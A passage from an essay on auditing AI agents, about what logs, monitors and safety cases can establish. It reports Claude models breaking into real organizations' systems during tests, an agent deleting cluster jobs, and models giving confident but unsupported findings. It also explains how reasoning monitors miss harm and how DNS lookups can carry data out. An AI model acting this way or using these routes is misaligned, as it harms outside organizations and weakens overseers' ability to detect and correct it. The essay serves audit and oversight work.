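The answer is only as reliable as the 0.1 percent estimate. If the model was trained on 3,000 recorded operations, none of which sent anything, it might estimate the chance of a transmission at zero, which would imply that the script certainly sent nothing. But by the rule of three, 3,000 operations without a transmission are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1 percent. The same training data are therefore compatible with any answer from zero to 7.2 percent, and even that range holds only if this script behaves like the earlier ones.

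Bartocci and Grosu give the example of a rule that every a is eventually followed by c, and a record that reads a, b, b, c, gap, b, c. They write that nobody can be sure the rule holds. But if the run is over, the rule does hold, because the last c follows any a that occurred in the gap. An approval after the script could settle the claim about changes to report.pdf in the same way. If the record had ended at the gap, the auditor would need an estimate. It is therefore worth checking what the log proves before estimating anything.

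The original algorithm was slow, with an overhead often more than ten times that of monitoring the events themselves in the researchers' measurements. One later version is fast because it looks up the calculations in a table prepared in advance, but the table can take a lot of memory. Another follows a limited number of simulated copies of the program, called particles, and becomes more accurate as the number of particles grows. An auditor who works after the run usually has time to use the slow version.

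Another addition, the *peek*, is more useful for agents. At the end of a gap, the monitor makes a low-overhead observation of part of the program's state and uses it to correct the estimate. For instance, after report.py ends, the monitor could check how much data the machine has sent to outside addresses, which could move the probability of S close to zero or close to one.

Statistical models tend to fill gaps in a log with ordinary behavior. This is a more serious problem for agents than for Bartocci and Grosu's monitor, because the monitor creates its own gaps to save time, whereas an agent can create one by writing a script.

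### Anthropic's search of past runs

Anthropic has searched its own records several times for serious misconduct by Claude. The first search followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of tests in which the model has to break into a simulated computer system. A configuration error had left some test machines connected to the internet, and in six runs Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

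Anthropic reported in September that an AI agent had done the July search and had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation organization. They then widened the search. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed every flagged transcript.

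| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The runs overlooked in July | A fourth incident, from January |
| Wider scan, reported in September | About 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four incidents and nothing as severe |
| Further search, reported in October | Number not given | Less severe cases of four kinds; nothing as severe so far |

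Anthropic reviewed every run on its July list. A random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had an 88 percent chance of including none of the six that involved break-ins. In that case, the rule of three would have correctly put the rate of such runs below 0.1 percent (it was about one in 23,500), but nobody would have learned of the break-ins.

Reading every run on a list removes sampling error, but the list may be incomplete, as the July list was, or the reader may miss something. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* makes the narrower negative claim that, in evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox tooling, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources. A list of those runs should be easier to complete than a list of every run that might have had internet access.

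In the wider scan, only about 2 percent of the transcripts passed the first stage. Claude would never have reviewed a transcript in which a model reached the internet without leaving an address or another recognizable sign. Reviewers can also make systematic mistakes. Anthropic tested a different type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, on the known incidents. It would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Such a monitor is least reliable when a model has convinced itself that it is doing no harm.

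The wider scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. That result is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a scan that catches only 47 percent of such incidents, because 0.47^4 is about 5 percent. Even 47 percent is a generous lower bound, because the people who designed the scan already knew about all four. Finding four incidents suggests that the scan missed about 0.4 of an incident on average if it catches 90 percent of them, and about four if it catches half.

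Capture-recapture gives a more reassuring estimate, but it deserves little weight. The July search found three incidents and the wider scan found four, including those three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3, or four. Both searches used AI systems to search transcripts, so both could miss an incident that is hard to recognize in a transcript. The affected organizations' own security logs would be a separate record. Anthropic told two of the three organizations from the July search about the incidents, and neither had noticed anything beforehand, so the lack of complaints from other organizations is weak evidence that nothing else happened.

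Nobody outside Anthropic can do even this much arithmetic for the less severe behavior reported in October. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of cases, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier ones and found none "to date". Its later search for milder cases is still going on. The statement that the cases had minimal real-world impact applies only to those identified so far, so it can't be used to estimate how many others there are or how serious they might be.

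The searches are also weak evidence of how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary users. The largest groups that Anthropic names in the wider scan come from testing and training, and it considers the four incidents unlikely to recur where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That may be right, but test runs are not a random sample of real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models studied had lower success rates in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect statements of the test's purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. Violation rates measured in tests may therefore be too high for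 real use, at least for models like these, and the size of the error depends on what each model believes about the test.

Anthropic no longer relies on searches alone for its internal evaluations and has switched off live internet access in all of them until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches this kind of behavior. If the block works, the claim that a model reached no outside website during those tests will depend on the block, and the auditor will need evidence about it instead of an estimate of c.

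## Stating limited claims in a safety case

A working network block or a clean gateway log can help someone decide whether to use an agent, but only if they know what it is evidence for. In many industries, engineers explain this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a widely used definition of one as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case therefore covers only that use and environment, and its author has to state these limits accurately.

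### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement the case has to establish. Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a log or a test result, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. For the customer report, the claim might be that no message left the company through the mail gateway. The evidence would be the gateway's log, which lists no outside recipients. The argument would be that the gateway writes an entry for every message it delivers and that no entries from this run are missing.

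Safety case authors sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize an AI safety case that puts evidence directly under the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". When a negative claim rests on a log, the missing step is usually the one about the log's coverage. The author goes straight from "the log contains no violation" to "no violation occurred", so readers can't see which assumption to challenge.

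Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because its developer can't find problems with it at deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they don't crash in tests. A network block that engineers set up before an agent's run is such a decision, while a clean log is more like a test flight without a crash.

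A defeater is a reason why a step in the case may fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". For the gateway claim, one defeater is that the gateway stopped logging for part of the run.

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including its assumptions, where it applies, how severe it is, what risk remains after mitigation, and what should prompt another review. An engineer documenting the defeater "report.py left a process running" would note that it threatens any claim about what the script sent, that it applies only if the sandbox lets child processes keep running after the command ends, and that engineers should reopen it whenever they change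 the sandbox.

A safety case can include unresolved defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists its defeaters in a table and leaves several open. It treats an open defeater as a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as a sign that the case will fail. One open defeater, which the table marks as impossible to resolve with further evidence, is that continued use of an agent may change employees' behavior in unforeseeable ways.

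### How AI companies word absence

AI companies have begun to publish risk reports that resemble safety cases, rest partly on monitoring, and avoid the word "never" in their main conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In its April 2026 update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than before, and said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. This wording is more defensible than a denial of any risk, because an incomplete log can support a statement about probability.

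In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews the report's argument, which starts with claims about what the models can do covertly and concludes that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. The argument supports a rating of "very low", but Anthropic reported "low" because it had become less certain. The argument also relies partly on the premise that Anthropic's monitoring would catch serious misbehavior. Thezvi doubts this, among other things, because Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only through a retrospective search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure.

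The same report contains a good example of the phrase "no evidence". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, filters against biological weapons work did not run on traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the logging of their warnings, so the warning log would have been empty whatever the contractors had asked. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts retained from about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

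"We found no evidence of misuse" is a positive claim about a search, and it stays true however poor the search was. How strongly it suggests that there was no misuse depends on what share of any misuse the search would have found. Readers need an estimate of that share alongside the claim. One way to get it is to plant known examples of misuse among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

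Anthropic was more explicit about an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Neither logging nor offline monitoring covered the employee who had started the agent. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this without a record. In effect, Anthropic treats the claim about the agent's intent as "undecidable" and identifies the missing record.

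Companies also differ in how they describe coverage. By ai.rud.is's account, the August report gives a separate figure for each kind of internal traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Extended-thinking outputs from common agent software | All |
| Extended-thinking outputs with signs of tool use | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
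| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

All the cyber incidents behind the higher rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent, which an average over all traffic would have hidden. OpenAI gives a single figure for its internal agents. IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1 percent of the traffic is outside monitoring, mainly in custom or local setups. This shows the size of the gap and roughly where it is, but not whether misbehavior is more common there. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, but doesn't give the size or location of the remaining gap.

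All of this evidence comes from the companies' own records of their models. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says in a letter to Anthropic that it had asked about evidence other than transcripts. The office argues that transcripts are weak evidence when a model can convince itself that a real target is simulated.

### What makes a claim auditable

An outside auditor needs more than careful wording. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if its author has specified four things:

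1. The policy, including its version.
2. The scope, meaning which actions and what period the claim covers.
3. The records needed to settle the claim, with the writer of each. The auditor must be able to obtain them.
4. The decision rule that turns those records into a verdict.

The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work that requires a practitioner to check, before accepting a job, that the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable. The claim "Our agent is safe" can be rejected without reading a log, because it names no policy, scope or records. The author must also fix the decision rule before seeing the records, since otherwise they could pick a rule that gives the answer they want.

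The decision rule gives one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope followed a policy. "Supported" requires evidence that the records captured every such action and that each one complied. "Contradicted" requires one authenticated violation and, if the violation is a missing approval, a complete record of approvals. In every other case the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the question.

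### The March emails

Zhao applies this to an invented firm whose agent summarizes legal files and emails documents. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". To make the claim auditable, Zhao limits it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and to version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email is sent. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each write a separate log.

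The case goes through five states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree about one email | That email complied |
| C | The gateway delivered an email, and the complete grant log contains no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | The grant log for the relevant hour is lost | That email is undecidable |
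| E | The agent's signed log has three emails, and the gateway's has four from the same account | The fourth email is undecidable |

In state A, the configuration lets the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration also includes an approval step. These settings are evidence of what the agent could have done in March, but not of what it did.

State C decides the case. On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address after someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window. P-7 requires a grant, and the authorization server had issued none. The firm might well say that a person approved the email, since the chat software recorded the click under a user's account. But the audited party wrote the only record of the click, and Zhao proves that an approval recorded only by that party can never support a claim of this kind. The contradiction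 doesn't show that the user wanted to stop the email, and no record in the case could show what the user understood.

One email is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month. Even without that email, the claim would lack support until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant, which the emails in states D and E would prevent. Zhao invented these records for teaching and has not tested the method, but proposes a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the wrong verdicts.

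### Occurrence and completeness

Comparing two logs in both directions tests occurrence and completeness. Financial auditors take this distinction from the standard ISA 315. A company that wants to look profitable may record sales that never took place, which a test of occurrence can catch, or leave out debts, which requires a test of completeness to find. In the March case, the agent's log is incomplete because it omits the fourth email, which is in the gateway's log.

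Evidence that an action happened can support a claim that the agent did it, but a claim that the agent didn't do something needs evidence that the log is complete. Financial auditors can usually find both kinds of evidence outside the company they are auditing, because its banks, customers and suppliers keep their own records. For example, they can ask a supplier how much the company owes it and check that the debt appears in the company's books. As Zhao points out, there are no such outside records for an agent's log by default, so the company running the agent has to arrange for them before the run.

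### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that prepares customer reports probably isn't.

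Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. Janssen adds that the article does not, on its face, require a log to label events by legal category. A log can establish whether protected data left a controlled environment only if it labels the kind of data and the boundary each channel crosses. A company could therefore comply with Article 12 and be unable to show that its agent leaked nothing. Janssen thinks that Article 14, on human oversight, gives a stronger reason to keep fuller records, since a log that can't be used to settle such questions is poor evidence that anyone could oversee the system effectively.

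### Recording what a verdict does not establish

Readers can overinterpret even a correct verdict. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) studies records of decisions that give something an official status, and observes that people take "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use". Readers can similarly take an auditor's "no violations found" to mean "no violations occurred".

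Brandes proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer, including what a status does not establish and what must stay true for it to hold. In one of Brandes's invented records, a review board releases an image for a campaign's web page. Under the record's terms, this does not clear the image for paid social media, and the release lapses if the license does. Auditors of the customer report could likewise state that their finding about the gateway does not rule out that data left by another route.

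Including a box for limitations on a form doesn't ensure that people state them, because they can leave it empty or fill it with stock wording. Brandes had earlier written a data format with a section for each of the ten answers. In a test on 60 records, each with one answer blanked out, the format's own validation accepted all 60. Further checks can catch a blank, but only a reader can judge whether an answer is specific enough to use, and only evidence from outside the record can show that it is true.

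### Three honest versions of one sentence

Suppose the company wants to say of the customer report that "the agent never sent customer data outside the company". The six-line log can't support that. Depending on what else the company had in place, an auditor might be able to assert one or more of the following:

- **Gateway claim:** During this run, the mail gateway delivered no message from the agent's machine to an address outside the company.
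- **Sandbox claim:** Even if report.py did everything its sandbox allowed, it could not have sent data outside the company.
- **Sensor claim:** The sensor on the company's outgoing traffic, which caught all 59 test transmissions of dummy customer records, flagged nothing during this run.

The gateway claim covers a single route. The sandbox claim is an over-approximation because it allows for anything the script could have done unseen. The sensor claim depends on measured coverage. If the sensor detects 59 out of 59 staged violations, its detection rate is at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

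| Claim | Assumptions | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The gateway logs every message it delivers, with all recipients; its log for the run is intact | The gateway's log; entry numbers without gaps; a test message that appears in the log | A company address forwards mail to an outside one; the gateway held a message and delivered it after the run |
| Sandbox | The sandbox blocked all network access for the script and everything it started, until the last process ended; no other program passes the script's files on | The settings in force that day and their change history; failed test connections from the same sandbox; a list of leftover processes | A leftover process regained access; the script saved data in a folder that copies itself to an outside service |
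| Sensor | Real transmissions would resemble the test ones; the sensor ran throughout | The test results; the sensor's log; a routine test signal during the run | The script encrypted the data first; the traffic took a path the sensor doesn't watch; someone had switched the sensor off |

Some of these defeaters are easy to overlook because the evidence looks perfect. If the manager's address is actually a mailing list with one outside member, the gateway's log may show only an internal recipient. A network block may have an exception for domain-name lookups, which turn a site's name into its numerical address. A script can put data into the names it looks up, and the lookups may carry that data to an outside server.

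### What the original sentence still needs

The gateway and sandbox claims cover different routes, so together they come close to the original sentence. The auditor has to add four things.

Most importantly, the safety case needs to argue that the agent had no other route to the outside. If the harness also offers a tool for fetching web pages, neither claim covers it. The auditor needs a list of the tools the agent had during the run. For any other tool that can reach outside, the auditor also needs either a complete record of its use or proof that it was disabled.

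The claims must also cover the same period. The gateway claim covers only the run, but a process the script left running could send data an hour later. The sandbox therefore has to stop such processes or keep them offline for as long as they run.

Next, the auditor has to say where the company's boundary is. After entry 2, the harness passed the contents of customers.csv to the language model. If an outside provider hosts that model, customer data left the company's servers before the script started, and the original sentence is false unless the company counts that provider as inside its boundary. The verdicts so far on this claim assume that the company runs the model on its own servers.

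Finally, someone has to deal with the defeaters in the table, for example by checking every recipient address for automatic forwarding.

Once these are in place, every route is either closed or has a complete record showing no outside transmission, so the original sentence is sound under the stated assumptions. The auditor doesn't have to work out which files contained customer data, because nothing was sent outside. If the gateway had delivered even one outside message, the auditor would have needed to know what it contained.

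The sensor claim is a useful check on the sandbox claim, but it is not part of this argument because a detection rate below 100 percent cannot establish "never". If an engineer had misconfigured the network block, the sensor would probably have flagged any data that got out. This check works only if the sensor and the block can fail independently. Anthropic's contractor filters lacked that independence, because one setting turned off both the safeguard and the record that would have shown it was off.

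### Objections to limited claims

People can easily drop a claim's limits when they quote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage of the August report led with the higher misalignment rating. A reader who sees only the new rating, "low", can't tell that Anthropic raised it mainly out of uncertainty.

Readers also fill gaps in the evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which read 64 cases from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. Each agent had to cite the inputs behind an action by short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table linked the labels to records. In 28 cases, nobody could identify the cited record without the table. When the researchers withheld it, the right answer was that the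 evidence was insufficient, but Sonnet gave a definite answer in 26 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21.

Many of these answers were correct guesses. In all, 22 of Sonnet's 26 matched the complete record, so a test that scored only accuracy would have given it credit for findings it could not support. With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple program that matched labels to records answered or abstained correctly every time. Yun and colleagues did not test human investigators, and neither model is among the newest. Still, the experiment shows why an author shouldn't rely on readers to notice what is missing.

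The best way to keep a claim's limit attached is to build it into the sentence, so that nobody can quote the claim without it. "The agent sent nothing outside (gateway traffic only)" loses its limit if someone drops the parenthesis. "The gateway delivered nothing outside" is harder to misquote because the limit is the subject of the sentence. Someone could still paraphrase it carelessly, so the record should also state what the claim leaves open.

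A harder objection is that a company can choose a scope that excludes the risk. Zhao's March claim covers only emails with attachments, so an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of an email would not violate it. A company can also leave out a risk without bad intent. A commentary titled *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's February 2026 report left the contractor traffic out of its risk assessment when the filters on that traffic had been off for months. thezvi disputes the August report's claim that its threat modeling is sufficient. The report examines eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and thezvi thinks that ruling out dangers already planned for is little evidence about unexpected ones.

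Publishing a claim's scope lets critics ask about what it omits, but they can't ask about a data pipeline they have never heard of. A better defense against omissions is to start from the harm and work back to the records. Feakins and colleagues describe this as normal practice in safety engineering, where a team identifies hazards before deciding how to control and monitor them. An auditor who starts from "customer data reaches an outsider" has to list every route by which that could happen and explain each one the claim leaves out. If the auditor starts from the available logs instead, they will tend to define the scope as whatever the logs cover.

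An approver can still use a limited claim, because the company can change the deployment to fit it. The gateway claim on its own is a poor reason to let an agent handle customer data. But if the company can support the sandbox claim only while the network is off, it can approve the agent for work that needs no network and refuse the rest.

Limited claims can also support each other. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that many of its defeaters would be fatal to a case that relied only on a model's inability to do harm. They matter less in its own case, which relies heavily on control measures and other safeguards. Similarly, a doubt about the sensor in the customer report would be fatal to a case that relied on the sensor alone, but it matters little if the script had no network access.

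The last objection is that no safety case could pass if auditors demanded complete records. Financial auditors work with samples and with materiality, tolerating errors too small to change a reader's decision. Zhao sets both aside. An auditor of agents could reasonably tolerate a log that misses some reads of harmless files.

A single transmission of the customer file could be material, though, so tolerance doesn't help with that claim. But the claim needs complete records only of transmissions to the outside on routes that the company has left open. The log can omit every file that report.py read and every process it started. If the script ran with an open network and nothing recorded its traffic, a case for "never" ought to fail. The company can still publish the gateway claim, add that it doesn't know what the script sent, and close the network before the next run.
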